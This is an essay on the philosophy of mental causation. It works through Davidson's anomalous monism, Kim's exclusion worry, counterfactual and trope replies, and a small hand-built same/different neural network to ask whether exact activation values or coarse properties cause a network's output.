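# Particular activations or their properties: what causes a neural network's output, and what this means for mental causation

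## The question, and a small network to test it on

Mental causation is the influence of minds on the physical world, especially on the movements of their own bodies. For example, someone who sprains an ankle feels pain and goes to the freezer for ice, and someone who intends to see a film gets into the car. Hardly anyone doubts that the pain and the intention had something to do with these actions, but it is hard to say how. For the last half-century, most philosophers who work on the problem have assumed that a pain is an event in the brain. They ask whether its being *a pain* matters to what happens next, or whether only its electrical and chemical properties do.

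Artificial neural networks raise a question of the same form. When a network produces an output, an engineer can describe the cause by giving the numbers that some of its units took, or by giving a property that those numbers share with many others, such as encoding "these two items differ". Both descriptions seem true. The question is whether they refer to one cause or two and, if the numbers were already enough to produce the output, what the shared property could have added.

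### Runs, activations and directions

A neural network consists of layers of connected units, and each connection has a numerical weight. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function to that sum and passes the result to the next layer, as Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). Training adjusts the weights. After training they stay fixed, and only the numbers that the units compute vary from input to input. A *run* is one pass of one input through the network (engineers say "forward pass"). An *activation* is the numerical value of a unit on a run, or the list of values of a group of units.

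The word "activation" can mean two things, and the difference matters later. A *particular activation* is an occurrence that happens only once. An *activation value* is the number itself, or the exact list of numbers, and it can recur on any number of runs. If a unit takes the value 0.7 on Monday's run and again on Tuesday's, there are two particular activations but only one activation value. Philosophers would call a particular activation a token, which is confusing here because people who work on language models use "token" for a piece of text.

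Two units give two numbers on each run, so their joint activation is a point on a plane with one axis per unit. A thousand units give a point in a thousand-dimensional space, where the same arithmetic applies. A *direction* in that space assigns each unit a fixed coefficient, and an activation's score along the direction is the sum of each unit's number multiplied by its coefficient. With the coefficients (1, 1), the activation (0.2, 0.9) scores 1.1. Researchers care about directions because single units often don't correspond to single features. Where a network encodes features along directions that do not line up with its units, each unit carries a mixture of several features, as Millière and Buckner point out in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. A direction together with a threshold also gives the simplest sort of *coarse property*, a property that many different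 activation values share. In the example, indefinitely many activations score above 1, and they all lie on one side of a line.

This report often refers to two experimental techniques. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution on a run by setting its activation to zero, to an average or to an unrelated value. If performance then drops sharply, researchers take this as evidence that the network relies on the component. *Activation patching* replaces a component's activation on one run, the base run, with the same component's activation from another, the donor run. In Millière and Buckner's example, a language model is given "The capital of Germany is", and one component's activation is replaced with its activation from a run about France. The model then outputs "Paris", which suggests that the component holds information on which the answer causally depends.

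### From souls to properties

The older problem of mental causation was about souls. René Descartes held that minds and bodies are different kinds of thing, since minds think but take up no space, while bodies take up space but do not think. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to ask him how a soul could then move a body, since movement seems to require a push, and a push requires contact.

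Few philosophers now believe in souls of that kind. The current revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) presents the later debate on the assumption that every particular mental event is a physical event, a view called the token identity theory. This view answers Elisabeth's question, because if a decision is a brain event, it can cause an arm to rise in whatever way brain events generally do.

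The remaining worry is about properties. When a square paperweight is dropped into soft clay, its shape determines the shape of the dent and its mass determines the depth, but its colour affects neither. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the note may be a word with a meaning, but the glass breaks because of the pitch and loudness, and would have broken even if the word had meant something else. So an event can have a certain property and cause an effect without causing it *because of* that property. The modern problem is whether mental properties are like the paperweight's shape or like the meaning of the soprano's word. For example, a person walks to school by a certain route, and the event in her brain that set her going was a belief about the way. Did its being that belief matter to where she went?

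A widely held view about mental properties makes it hard to dismiss the soprano as an oddity. A human, a cat and an octopus can all be in pain, though presumably in rather different physical conditions. Philosophers call pain *multiply realisable* because it can be present through different, more specific properties, its *realisers*. If that is right, pain is not identical with any one of these physical properties. But whenever pain is present, so is some realiser, which looks sufficient for the wincing that follows. According to the exclusion argument, the pain itself therefore does not cause the wincing.

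The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this reasoning threatens the causal status of any property, mental or not, that has multiple physical realisers, including the properties that biologists, meteorologists and geologists cite as causes. Some philosophers find this reassuring, since an argument that implies hurricanes have no causal powers is probably mistaken. Others reply that the causal powers of hurricanes are also open to question. On both views, the problem is how coarse properties relate to specific ones, so it can arise in a system with no mental life.

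*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) begins by imagining sciences of the mind in which investigators could record everything in a brain and intervene on any part of it with perfect precision. Neuroscientists are nowhere near this, but people who study artificial networks often have such access, limited only by the available computation, which makes these networks useful for testing the question. Networks also fit the starting point of the modern debate, because no one supposes that a network's encoding of "different" is an extra thing that exists alongside its activations. Arguments that depend on what it is like to feel pain, or on the norms of rationality that govern talk of belief, are harder to carry over, because a handful of sums gives them nothing to apply to.

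### A network of thirteen numbers

The example comes from the same paper and uses a task from comparative psychology, a version of which David Premack described in 1983. A subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, is also the relation within the second. The correct answer for two circles followed by two squares is "yes". It is also "yes" for a circle and a square followed by a triangle and a star, because each pair contains a difference. For two circles followed by a circle and a square, it is "no". The task is interesting because it asks for a relation between relations. Chimpanzees and children as young as two can do it, but only with explicit symbolic help, and pigeons have not managed it.

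An obvious procedure is to compare the first two items, compare the second two, and then compare the results. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that does this with thirteen variables: four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. (A hidden layer is one between input and output.) They chose its weights by hand, and they caution that training doesn't produce such a tidy network. In a network trained on the same task, the steps of the procedure did not correspond to any grouping of units. They corresponded to directions in a hidden layer, which were found only by rotating the layer's axes. The handmade network is easier to study because a reader can check every number in it with pencil and paper.

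Let each input be 0 or 1. The inputs x₁ and x₂ form the first pair, x₃ and x₄ the second. Every unit after the inputs applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Writing h for the first hidden layer, k for the second and y for the output, the whole network is as follows, with the weights as the coefficients:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
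- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)
- k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) and k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)
- k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and k₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)
- y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

An output above zero means that the two relations differ, and an output of zero means that they are alike.

The minus signs in the last line need a word, because Geiger and colleagues print those two weights as +0.99. That must be a slip. With +0.99 the input (1, 0, 1, 0), where both pairs contain a difference, would yield 1.98, and a positive output is the wrong answer. The example is a simplified form of one in a longer paper by an overlapping team. There Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the larger network's output in a single formula:

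||a − b| − |c − d|| − (1 − ε)|a − b| − (1 − ε)|c − d|

The last two terms both carry a minus sign, and with ε = 0.01 the coefficients come out at −0.99.

The sum h₁ + h₂ is the size of the difference within the first pair, regardless of its direction, and h₃ + h₄ is the size of the difference within the second. The units k₁ and k₂ compare these two sizes. If the inputs were only 0s and 1s, this comparison would be enough and the subtraction would be unnecessary. The subtraction is needed when differences vary in size, as they do in the larger network, where each shape is a pair of decimal numbers. For example, the input (3, 0, 1, 0) has a difference of 3 in the first pair and 1 in the second, so k₁ is 2, which looks like a mismatch even though both pairs contain a difference. Subtracting 0.99 × 4, or 3.96, makes the total negative, so ReLU correctly sets it to 0. If the weight were −1 instead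 of −0.99, the output would be 0 for every input. With −0.99, one hundredth of the difference remains when exactly one pair contains a difference.

The first of the two runs that matter most has input (1, 0, 0, 0). The first hidden unit is ReLU(1 − 0) = 1 and the second is ReLU(0 − 1) = 0. The second pair of inputs is (0, 0), so h₃ and h₄ are both 0, and the first hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 0). In the next layer, k₁ = 1, k₂ = ReLU(−1) = 0, k₃ = 1 and k₄ = 0. The output is 1 + 0 − 0.99 − 0 = 0.01.

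With input (0, 1, 0, 0), the first two hidden units swap values compared with the previous run. The first is ReLU(0 − 1) = 0 and the second is ReLU(1 − 0) = 1, so the first hidden layer is (0, 1, 0, 0). The second hidden layer is still (1, 0, 1, 0), and the output is still 0.01.

| Input | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | different | same |
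| (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | different | same |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | same | same |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | same | same |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | different | different |

### One property, two realisers

The hidden units h₁ and h₂ deal with the first pair. They take equal values when the pair's members are the same and unequal values when they differ. "The first pair differs" is therefore a coarse property of their joint activation, with two realisers, (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is about the smallest possible case of multiple realisation. Saying that the units' inequality "encodes" a difference in the first pair means only that, on every run, the units are unequal exactly when the pair differs, and that the output depends on this inequality.

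The coarse property also *supervenes* on the activation value, which means that two runs of this network cannot differ in the coarse property without differing in the activation value. If the first pair registers as different on one run and as the same on another, the activation value (h₁, h₂) must differ between the runs. But the activation value can differ while the coarse property stays the same, as with (1, 0) and (0, 1). The supervenience holds only if the weights are fixed, because the same pair of numbers could encode something else or nothing in a network with other weights. Supervenience alone doesn't establish whether a property causes anything, so philosophers who disagree about whether mental properties do causal work can still agree that mental properties supervene on physical ones.

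Both realisers score 1 along the direction (1, 1), and the value for "same", (0, 0), scores 0. Since h₁ and h₂ enter the second hidden layer only as the sum h₁ + h₂, this score is the only thing about them that affects later layers. No one could tell from the second hidden layer which of the two inputs the network had received. Exchanging (1, 0) for (0, 1) doesn't change the output, whichever of the four possible second pairs accompanies them.

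The same table can be used to argue just as easily for either side. Swapping the realisers of the coarse property makes no difference to the output and removing the property does, which suggests that the property is the cause. But on the run with input (1, 0, 0, 0), the units had the values (1, 0), and those values, with h₃ and h₄ at 0 and the weights as they are, fix the output at 0.01. The calculation above didn't use the property of encoding "different", and no step was missing that the property could have supplied. Further measurement won't decide between these arguments, because we already have all the numbers. Geiger and colleagues say something similar of networks in general, that there is an obvious sense in which the low-level causal facts are fully known from the start. They take the open question to be when a simpler, higher-level account is faithful to those facts. Philosophers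 can also ask whether a faithful account names causes.

### Singular and general, particular and property

Disputes of this sort often go wrong because people run together two distinctions that both travel under the words "token" and "type".

One is a distinction between causal claims. A claim of *singular causation* says that this event caused that one. A claim of *general causation* relates kinds of event, or variables, across many cases. Both can be true of the small network:

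- Singular: on the run with input (1, 0, 0, 0), the activation of the first hidden unit caused the output to be positive.
- General: in this network, the activation of the second hidden unit influences whether the output is positive.

According to *From Type to Token* (2026), regularities across a population support a general causal claim, whereas a singular claim depends on what would have happened to the particular event under other conditions. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl use such counterfactuals to define an "actual cause", and *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies their definition to the predictions of neural networks. Roughly, a variable's value is an actual cause of an outcome if changing it to some other value would have prevented the outcome, possibly with certain other variables held at the values they actually had.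 The first hidden unit's value meets this definition on this run, because changing h₁ from 1 to 0 and recomputing the later layers lowers the output from 0.01 to 0.

The general claim about the second hidden unit is true because of runs like the one with input (0, 1, 0, 0), where setting that unit to zero makes the output no longer positive. On the run with input (1, 0, 0, 0), the unit is already at zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing. A component can therefore matter in general but contribute nothing on a particular run. Interpretability research mostly deals with general claims. For example, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines a causal query as a quantity about a network together with a distribution of inputs. One of its sample queries is how much an attention head, a component of a language model, contributes to correct factual recall. The answer would be an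 average, which would not show what the head did on any one run.

Singular claims are complicated further by an influential 2004 argument from the philosopher Ned Hall, cited in *From Type to Token*, that the word "causation" covers two concepts. These are dependence, where the effect would not have happened without the cause, and production, where a process leads from the cause to the effect. In the small network, the two concepts seem to give different answers. The process that led to 0.01 was a series of multiplications and additions on exact numbers, but given that the second pair was (0, 0), a positive output depended only on h₁ and h₂ being unequal. This may partly explain why each side finds its own answer so obvious, though it does not show that either is wrong.

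The other distinction concerns what did the causing, or what about the cause made it effective. There are three candidates, and each goes with a different sentence about the run with input (1, 0, 0, 0):

- The particular activation: what happened in h₁ and h₂ on this run caused the positive output.
- Its exact value: the output was positive because h₁ and h₂ had the values (1, 0).
- A coarse property: the output was positive because h₁ and h₂ had unequal values, and so encoded that the first pair differs.

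The first sentence names an event without specifying which of its features mattered, much as "the paperweight caused the dent" doesn't mention shape or colour. The other two each pick out a feature, and they imply conflicting things about what would have happened otherwise. Taken at face value, the second suggests that the output might have been different with (0, 1) in place of (1, 0), but it would have been the same.

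All three sentences are singular, including the third, even though many activations share the property it cites. Similarly, "This dent is square because the paperweight was square" is about one dent, even though many things are square. General claims can cite exact values ("whenever the first hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0.01") or coarse properties ("whenever exactly one pair differs, the output is positive"), but they cannot cite a particular activation, since it occurs only once. An experimenter who patches thousands of runs and finds a reliable effect has therefore supported a general claim, and still has to say whether the exact values or a coarse property accounts for it. An argument that the particular activation caused this output does not show whether the output occurred because of that activation's coarse property.

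Some philosophers would redraw the list, because they hold that the properties that cause things are themselves particulars. On this view, two square paperweights each have their own squareness, however alike they are. Such a property is usually called a *trope*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the mental trope and the physical trope can then be identical, even though the types they fall under are distinct. In the network, the activation's being (1, 0) and its being unequal would be a single trope classified in two ways, so they would not compete as causes. Critics reply that the original question then arises again, because we can ask whether the trope has its effects as a member of one type or the other.

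Everyone in that exchange assumes that a cause has its effects in virtue of some of its features, as does anyone who argues for the exact value or for the coarse property. Donald Davidson, whose 1970 paper "Mental Events" shaped much of the modern debate, rejected that assumption.

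## Do events cause things in virtue of their properties?

### Two accounts of what an event is

Davidson's objection comes from his view of events. In *Mental Events*, he treats them as unrepeatable individuals with dates, such as a particular volcanic eruption or the 1968 World Series. One event can have many descriptions. "The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79" and "the cause of the destruction of Pompeii" refer to the same event, although they tell us different things about it.

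On this view, if one event caused another, it did so however we describe them. Explanation, however, does depend on description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* gives the example of a bomb that brings down a bridge. If the explosion was the most newsworthy event of the day, then it is true that the most newsworthy event of the day caused the bridge to collapse, but this doesn't explain why the bridge collapsed.

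Jaegwon Kim, by contrast, thought of an event as an object's having a property at a time. On this view, as Moore and Campbell (2015) state in *On the Metaphysics of Mental Causation*, two events are identical if and only if they have the same object, property and time. So a person's being in pain at noon and her being in a certain brain state at noon are one event only if being in pain and being in that brain state are the same property.

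Davidson's and Kim's accounts give different meanings to "the activation caused the output". Take the small network's run with input (1, 0, 0, 0). The first pair of inputs differs, the two hidden units that deal with that pair take the values (1, 0), and the output is 0.01, which counts as positive. For Davidson, one event in those two units caused one event in the output unit. The causal claim is true whether we call the cause "the units' taking the values (1, 0)", "the units' being unequal" or "the occurrence that the engineer logged at noon". For Kim, having the values (1, 0) and being unequal are different properties, because units with the values (0, 1) are unequal too. So two events occurred in the same units on the same run, and "the activation caused the output" doesn't specify which was the cause. The effect also splits into two events, the output's being 0.01 and its being positive.

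Kim's account need not posit so many events. Moore and Campbell discuss a woman of 115 kilograms who steps on a scale. Her step was also a step by someone over 100 kilograms, but they suggest counting one event, defined by her exact weight, and treating "over 100 kilograms" as a further property of that event. By the same reasoning, the event in the hidden units would be their having the values (1, 0), and the inequality of those values would be a further property of that event. We can then ask, as with Davidson's events, whether the event had its effect because of that property.

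Philosophers usually cite the paperweight and the soprano to show that this is a real question. The paperweight's shape and mass each account for a different feature of the dent, so relevance links a property of the cause to a property of the effect. In Ted Honderich's similar case, someone puts green fruit on a scale, and the pointer moves because of the fruit's weight, not its colour. The colour may still be relevant to a different effect, such as catching a customer's eye, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Properties and Causal Relevance* notes.

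The network shows the same pairing if its inputs can be numbers other than 0 and 1. With input (3, 0, 0, 0), the two hidden units take the values (3, 0) and the output is 3 − 2.97 = 0.03. As long as the second pair of inputs is (0, 0), the size of the hidden units' sum determines how large the output is, while the fact that the sum is above zero determines that the output is positive.

Davidson can accept without qualification that the soprano's singing of a certain word shattered the glass, but it would be a mistake to infer that the word's meaning contributed anything. The network has a similar property, namely which of its first two hidden units is larger. With input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first unit is larger than the second. With input (0, 1, 0, 0), the second is larger, but the output is the same. The particular activation that caused the output on the first run had a larger first unit,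 but this property made no difference to the output.

### Anomalous monism

Davidson's theory of mind starts from three principles, all of which he believed, although they seem to conflict:

- *Causal interaction*: some mental events cause physical events or are caused by them. Someone's perceptions, calculations and decisions, for example, played a part in the sinking of the *Bismarck*.
- *The nomological character of causality* ("nomological" means "to do with laws"): whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two. A strict law is one without exceptions.
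- *The anomalism of the mental*: there are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

If decisions cause movements, and every cause falls under a strict law, there would seem to be strict laws about decisions, but according to the anomalism principle there are none.

Davidson assumed the principles about interaction and law, and argued for anomalism. Suppose we define believing that there is life on Mars, in purely behavioural terms, as answering "yes" when asked whether there is. A man's "yes" shows that he has the belief only if he understands English and meant to produce that sound as an answer. Each repair to the definition brings in another mental condition. Davidson thought this happens because we can't attribute beliefs one at a time. We make sense of a belief by fitting it with the person's other beliefs, desires and intentions, and we have to find the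 whole pattern more or less rational.

Davidson compared the role of rationality in attributing beliefs to the role of transitivity in measuring length. Nobody can assign lengths to objects unless "longer than" is transitive, meaning that if one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third. Transitivity is part of what makes the numbers lengths, and rationality is likewise part of what makes certain states beliefs. Physical descriptions don't have to meet a requirement of rationality. Davidson concluded that generalisations linking mental and physical descriptions will always be rough. He admitted that his argument was not a proof, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on his theory, philosophers still lack a clear account of how rationality leads to anomalism.

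Davidson uses his view of events to resolve the conflict. Suppose that a decision caused an arm to rise. By the principle about laws, the two events fall under a strict law when suitably described. By anomalism, that law can't be stated in mental terms. It must therefore be a physical law, since only physics promises a complete system of strict laws. So the decision has a physical description, which makes it a physical event. Davidson called this position *anomalous monism*: every mental event that interacts with physical events is itself a physical event, but no strict laws connect mental kinds with physical kinds.

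Earlier identity theorists expected the evidence for identity to come from lawlike correlations between mental and physical kinds. Davidson's argument instead requires that no such correlations be strict. It also allows us to know that a decision is identical with some physical event without knowing which one.

Critics accepted Davidson's claim that mental events are physical events, but objected that his view made their mental properties causally irrelevant. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gus decides to light the room and flips a switch. His decision is a physical event, so it caused the light to go on. But the strict law that covers the case refers only to the event's physical properties. In the 1980s, Frederick Stoutland, Honderich, Ernest Sosa and Kim all concluded that, on Davidson's view, the event's being a decision had nothing to do with the result. Philosophers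 call a property that has causes but no effects *epiphenomenal*, and the standard charge against anomalous monism became that it makes mental properties epiphenomenal.

Honderich's version moves from the claim that every cause must have lawlike physical properties to the claim that a cause has its effects only by virtue of those properties. The second claim doesn't follow, because a necessary condition need not be an explanation. A person can talk only if she was born, for example, yet her birth doesn't explain her ability to talk. This objection doesn't show, however, that the decision had its effects even partly because it was a decision.

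None of this shows that the network's coarse property is causally irrelevant. With fixed weights and inputs of 0 or 1, the output is positive whenever exactly one pair differs, without exception. If figuring in a strict law made a property relevant, "the first pair differs" would qualify, along with the sameness of the second pair. Any reason for calling it irrelevant must come from somewhere else, such as the fact that the exact values were enough to produce the output. Kim's later exclusion argument starts from this point.

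### A test for relevance

Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer replied to the critics in 1987 with an account of when a property matters. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's statement of it, event *a*'s being F brings about event *b*'s being G when four conditions hold:

1. The first event, *a*, is a cause of the second, *b*.
2. Each event really has its property: F in the case of *a*, G in the case of *b*.
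3. Without F in the first event, the second would have lacked G.
4. Neither logic nor metaphysics ties the presence of F in the one to the presence of G in the other.

The requirement of independence excludes cases in which F guarantees G by definition. The counterfactual, the claim about what would have happened otherwise, matters more. If the event in Gus's brain had not been a decision to turn on the light, his movement would not have been a flipping of the switch. Such counterfactuals don't need strict laws. After a match has lit, we can be confident that it would not have lit if nobody had struck it, even though many struck matches fail to light. LePore and Loewer thought that Davidson could allow rough laws linking mental and physical properties, and that these were enough.

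We can now apply the conditions to the network. Let *a* be what happened in the hidden units h₁ and h₂ on the run with input (1, 0, 0, 0), and *b* what happened in the output unit. F is the property of encoding that the first pair differs, which amounts to the units having unequal values, and G is being positive. Event *a* caused *b*, the units were unequal, and the output was positive. F and G are also independent. With input (1, 0, 1, 0), the units are unequal but the output is 0. With input (0, 0, 1, 0), the units are equal but the output is 0.01, because only the second pair differs.

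Whether the counterfactual is true depends on how the units are made equal. Inputs can make them equal only at (0, 0), since h₁ is positive only when x₁ is the larger input and h₂ only when x₂ is. With (0, 0), and the second pair unchanged, the output is 0, so the counterfactual is true if the inputs make the units equal. But an experimenter can also set the units' values directly. If she sets both to 1, k₁ and k₃ are both 2 and the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which is positive.

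The property "the first pair differs" passes the test when we compare the run only with others that some input could produce. It can fail if we also allow values that no input produces. A similar property, that the two units' sum is above zero, passes in both cases, because ReLU never gives a negative number and so the sum is zero only if both units are at 0. The two properties always occur together on runs that inputs produce, so we could never learn from observing those runs which one the output depends on.

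### Screening off

Kim and others doubted that counterfactuals are enough to show that a mental property is causally relevant. Something in the world must make a counterfactual true. Perhaps the switch-flipping depends on the mental property only because the mental property depends on a physical one, which alone is causally relevant.

LePore and Loewer considered a stricter test, motivated by the worry that when we imagine *a* without F, we may also be removing some other property that was really responsible for the effect. In this test, we remove F but hold fixed all the properties that might be its rivals. If the effect still occurs, those properties *screen off* F, and F was irrelevant. Suppose Gus's brain event had all its physical properties but was not a decision. He would presumably still flip the switch, because the physical properties fall under an exceptionless law, so the mental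 property fails the test.

LePore and Loewer granted this, but replied that the physical properties fail the test too. If the event had lacked its actual physical properties but still been a decision to turn on the light, Gus would, other things being equal, have flipped the switch anyway. Each kind of property therefore screens off the other. Since hardly anyone would say that the physical properties were irrelevant, the test must be too demanding.

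Louise Antony answered in 1991 that anomalous monism allows no such symmetry. If we took away the event's physical properties and left only the fact that it was a decision, we could not say what it would have caused, because on Davidson's view mental properties place no constraints on the causal structure of the world. This is a good objection to a defence of Davidson, but it depends entirely on his denial of strict laws about the mental.

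We can always work out what the network would have done, so we can try the stricter test in both directions. First we change the exact value (1, 0) but keep the inequality. With inputs limited to 0 and 1, this leaves (0, 1), and the output is still 0.01. The coarse property therefore screens off the exact value with respect to whether the output is positive. The reverse test would require us to remove the inequality but keep the value (1, 0). This is logically impossible, because making the units equal would change at least one of the numbers we have to hold fixed.

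The test looked possible in Gus's case because the objector assumed that a brain event could keep all its physical properties and stop being a decision. Davidson's view allows this, because his later papers adopt *weak* supervenience. On this view, physical properties fix mental ones in the actual world, but the same physical properties might have gone with different mental ones if the past or the laws of nature had been different. 1 and 0, however, would be unequal whatever the past or the laws of nature were.

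Rewiring the network while keeping the values the same bears on a separate problem, whether relational content can cause anything. If the first layer computed h₁ from x₁ alone and left h₂ at 0, the values (1, 0) would occur for the input pair (1, 1) as well as for (1, 0), so they would no longer encode a difference. The output on our run would still be 0.01. This changes what the values represent but leaves them as unequal as before.

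So the asymmetry that Antony found in Davidson's theory is reversed in the network. The exact value fails the stricter test, and nobody can apply the test to the coarse property, because no possible case keeps the values and the output but lacks the inequality. This removes one argument for calling the coarse property idle. It doesn't prove that the exact value was irrelevant. The run reached 0.01 by arithmetic on 1 and 0, and LePore and Loewer would say that the result again shows the test to be too demanding.

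The charge of freeloading is also less persuasive here than it was for Gus, because the counterfactual is true due to the weights, which pass on only the sum of h₁ and h₂. A critic can still insist that on this run it was the number 1 in the first unit that got multiplied and added.

### Hedged laws

Jerry Fodor thought in 1989 that LePore and Loewer's account was too weak. In his view, a property makes a difference if its presence is *sufficient* for the effect according to some law. Psychology seems to have no such laws, because its generalisations all hold only *other things being equal*. For example, someone who wants something, believes that she can get it by acting in a certain way, and judges that way best will form the intention and act on it, other things being equal. Fodor replied that when other things are equal, the mental properties do suffice, and that nobody could reasonably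 ask for more.

"If the first pair differs, the output is positive" is a hedged law of the network. It fails for the input (1, 0, 1, 0). Here the hedge covers exactly one condition, that the second pair is the same. Adding that condition gives a law without exceptions, still in terms of pairs that are the same or different. Davidson called a rough generalisation *homonomic* if further conditions in the same vocabulary can sharpen it, and *heteronomic* if it points to a precise law that only another vocabulary can express. The network's law is homonomic, but Davidson thought the laws of everyday psychology are heteronomic. This is why Fodor himself, and later Antony and Kim, doubted that anomalous monism could use Fodor's account. Davidson saw no difficulty, and by 1993 he was citing hedged laws in his own defence.

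Even where the account applies, a law can hold for reasons that have little to do with the properties it mentions. The law about intentions may be true only because every set of wants and beliefs rests on physical properties that produce the action, in which case the mental properties again contribute nothing. Fodor himself raised the question of mechanism. Sufficiency is also too weak a test, because a property can be sufficient for an effect by combining a relevant property with an irrelevant detail. In the network, "the first unit is larger than the second" is sufficient for a positive output whenever the second pair is the same, so it meets Fodor's standard as well as inequality does, even though which unit is larger makes no difference.

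### Davidson's reply

Davidson answered his critics in "Thinking Causes" (1993). He used their language in places, but his considered view was that their question rests on a mistake. Events simply cause things, and don't do so *qua* (as) mental or *qua* physical. He was suspicious of properties as his critics understood them, and preferred to speak of words and descriptions. On his view, an event is mental if a mental description is true of it, and physical if a physical description is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the critics' question, seen from his side, to asking whether an event had its effect because of its English description or its German one.

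Kim, Brian McLaughlin and Sosa all replied in the same year that this misses the point. Everyone in the dispute agreed that mental events have physical effects, but it was hard to see how their being mental could matter to what they cause.

The comparison with languages seems to break down in the case of the network. "Unequal" and its German translation are true of exactly the same activations. "Unequal" and "larger in its first unit" are both true of the activation on our run, but on some other runs only one of them is true, and on those runs the output corresponds to whether the activation is unequal. This fact about the network doesn't depend on how anyone describes the cause. Davidson could accept all of this as a point about explanation, since he held that explanations do depend on descriptions. His denial that events act "in virtue of" properties would then be a claim about the word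 "cause", and the critics could still ask which descriptions explain the effect.

Davidson's answer to that version of the question was that mental descriptions explain actions as actions, by giving the agent's reasons, and that no physical description can replace them for that purpose. If you ask a woman why she raised her hand, the answer "to greet a friend" makes her action intelligible, but a description of her brain activity and muscle contractions doesn't. This secures a place for mental descriptions in explanation, but it doesn't help with the network, because its units have no reasons.

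His other argument does apply to the network. He wrote that supervenience ensures that mental properties make a difference to what mental events cause. If two events differ mentally, they must differ physically, and physical differences affect what events cause. The network's coarse property supervenes on the exact values in the same way, and the exact values affect the output.

But this reasoning would also show that irrelevant properties make a difference. Two runs that differ in *which* hidden unit is larger also differ in exact values, so by Davidson's argument, which unit is larger would make a difference too. Yet the runs with inputs (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) differ in just this way and have the same output. Supervenience guarantees some difference in the exact values, but not that this difference affects the output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on anomalous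 monism also objects that Davidson has the dependence backwards. A mental difference requires a physical one because the physical difference accounts for it, which hardly shows that the mental property has any causal effect.

### Properties that are themselves particulars

Other philosophers keep the phrase "in virtue of" and rethink what a property is. John Heil observes in *Modes and mind* that nobody could state the problem without appealing to properties, so it seems natural to ask first what they are. Heil and David Robb hold that the properties that do the causing are tropes, which are particulars.

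Robb (2013), in *The Identity Theory as a Solution to the Exclusion Problem*, distinguishes three roles that philosophers give to properties. An apple's roundness is a *feature* because it makes it true that the apple is round. It is a *power* because the apple makes a round impression in clay in virtue of it. Roundness is also a *type*, something that all round things have in common. Robb argues that tropes fill the first two roles, while a type is a class of tropes that resemble each other. Red, for instance, includes the scarlet trope of his blanket and the crimson trope of his chair, which resemble each other closely enough to be red but not to be the same shade. Multiple realisation then shows only that mental types are not physical types, and every mental trope may still be a physical trope.

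In the network, the single trope on our run would belong to two classes. The narrow class would contain exactly similar tropes, one for every run on which the units have the values (1, 0), and the wider class would also include the (0, 1) tropes. "(1, 0)" would name the narrow class and "unequal" the wider one, and the trope itself would have caused the output.

Critics have attacked both parts of this view. Gibb, in *The Problem of Mental Causation and the Nature of Properties*, argues that if the tropes are identical, the types must be too, because the members of a genuine type resemble each other exactly. Robb answers that the members of a multiply realised type resemble each other less closely, as with red. Others object that a feeling of elation could survive the loss of a single neuron, whereas the physical trope could not, so the two can't be identical. Robb agrees that *some* elation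 could have occurred without that neuron, but sees no reason to think that this very trope could have. The corresponding question about the network is whether the inequality on our run would have been the same particular inequality if the values had been (0, 1). It's hard to see what could settle that, and the output doesn't depend on the answer.

In *How to be Psychologically Relevant*, Cynthia and Graham Macdonald argue that one event can be a single instance of two properties. Being red is a way of being coloured, so a red object needs nothing more to be coloured. If the instance of red has an effect, so does the instance of colour, because they are the same instance. Some philosophers read this view as a version of the trope reply, though Moore and Campbell describe it in terms of properties that many things share.

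Macdonald and Macdonald came to think that this was not enough for relevance. In their critics' example, a lump of putty on a metal mesh expands as it changes shape and falls through. If the change of shape and the expansion are a single instance, we have to say that the expansion made the putty fall, which is absurd. The same problem arises for the network, because on our run the units' being unequal and the first unit's being larger would be a single instance, but only the inequality mattered. Macdonald and Macdonald therefore add that a relevant property must also vary systematically with a property of the effect. While the second pair stays the same, inequality varies with a positive output, but which unit is larger does not. The requirement gives the right answer here, but it relies on a pattern across many runs rather than on the single run alone.

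Some object that the original question returns for tropes, since one can ask whether a trope has its effects *qua* mental or only *qua* physical. Robb replies that the question makes sense for events because events have properties, but that tropes have none. On his view, a painful feeling is a painful feel rather than something that has one, and a power to cause a movement doesn't have a further power to cause it. If tropes had tropes, he adds, those would have tropes in turn, and so on without end. He also argues that the same question arises for rivals who hold that mental properties are distinct from physical ones but closely tied to them. One can ask whether such a property has its effects because it is mental or merely because of the tie.

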